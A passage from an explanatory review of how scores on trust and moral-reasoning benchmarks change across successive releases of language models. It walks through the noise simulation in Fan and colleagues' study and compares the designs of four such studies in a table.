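*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied trust benchmarks, not moral reasons, but it is the only one of the four studies to compare the observed changes with a simulation in which the models had not changed. The researchers tested three successive releases from each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks covering truthfulness, fairness and safety. They used greedy decoding and averaged each score over three prompt templates. The 40 changes between neighbouring releases averaged 8.00 percentage points in absolute size.

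An average of absolute changes is above zero even when only noise is present, so 8.00 means little without a reference. Fan and colleagues simulated one:

1. For each family, benchmark and template, combine the correct answers of all three releases into one overall rate.
2. Replace each release's score with the result of about 200 coin tosses weighted by that rate.
3. Average over the three templates, calculate the 40 absolute changes and take their mean.
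4. Repeat this 5,000 times.

The simulated changes averaged 2.22 points, so the observed drift was 3.6 times that average. Calculating from the standard error gives a similar average, 2.3 points. At a rate of 55 percent, the standard error is 3.5 points for one template, 2.0 for the average of three, and 2.9 for the difference in that average between two releases. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is 0.8 times its standard error.

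The simulation treats every score as independent, as if each release had received a fresh random set of 200 items in every template. The real data differ in three ways.

All releases answered the same items, so the items' shared difficulty cancels out when one release's score is subtracted from another's, and the simulation overstates the noise. The three templates also used the same items, and for this reason the simulation understates it. If a release got the same items right in every template, averaging over templates would not reduce the noise, and the reference would rise by a factor of √3 to about 3.8 points. The score of the middle release in each family is also used to calculate two changes. If that score is too high by chance, the first change is too high and the second too low, so the 40 changes contain less information than 40 independent ones. Fan and colleagues acknowledge all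 three problems and do not turn their ratio into a p-value.

The overall average change of 8.0 points is about twice even the higher reference of 3.8. But the published scores differ by family, with average changes of 11.3 points for Qwen, 8.6 for Yi, 8.3 for Gemma and 3.7 for Mistral. Mistral's average change is no larger than the higher reference, so the evidence of drift on similar items is weak for that family.

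The reference also tests something different from a null comparison like Kaplan's, which uses repeated answers from one version. With greedy decoding, a second run of the same checkpoint would give nearly identical answers, so almost any change on these 200 items is a real change in the output, though it may not be a change in truthfulness or fairness. For one template, the researchers requested step-by-step reasoning and scored the last option letter as the answer, but they limited every response to 64 tokens. A version that wrote longer responses could reach that limit before giving its answer, and the software would then score whichever option the response had mentioned last.

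Fan and colleagues made their audit easier to trust by naming a single main measure, fixing the exact revision of every checkpoint, and checking how far the result depended on any one benchmark or family. Leaving each out in turn gave averages between 6.4 and 9.4 points. They conclude that a trust score should not be carried over from one release to the next, which is about as strong a conclusion as the data can support.

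### The designs side by side

| Study | Items and answers per version | Correction for many tests | What the reported uncertainty covers | What the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bin Ahmad and Takemoto | 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios, no repeats reported | None reported | No interval reported for changes between versions | Some updates moved choices away from human ones in dilemmas of this kind |
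| Han and Chua | 5 dilemmas, 10 runs according to the text | For the six pairs of chatbots, separately for each score | Sampling noise | Claude 4 and 4.1 ranked considerations differently on these dilemmas |
| *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* | 116 descriptions, 10 answers or token probabilities | None reported | Each company's average difference from people | Companies' models differ, and a trend across versions is worth testing |
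| Fan and colleagues | 1,000 items, 3 templates, greedy decoding | One main measure | Chance variation in scores treated as independent | Benchmark scores changed between releases, with weak evidence for Mistral |

None of the four studies reports an interval for the difference between two versions that accounts for how the difference varies across scenarios. None reports a null comparison, although Han and Chua could have made one by comparing two halves of each chatbot's runs. None reports deciding in advance how large a change would matter. Only Fan and colleagues varied the wording, and only Kirgis collected written explanations.

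Because bin Ahmad and Takemoto published their data and code, another researcher can calculate the missing intervals without querying the models again. Fan and colleagues state that they did not keep the answers to individual items, so a paired test would require rerunning the checkpoints, which is possible because they are public. The chatbots that Han and Chua tested in August 2025 may no longer be available in the same form.
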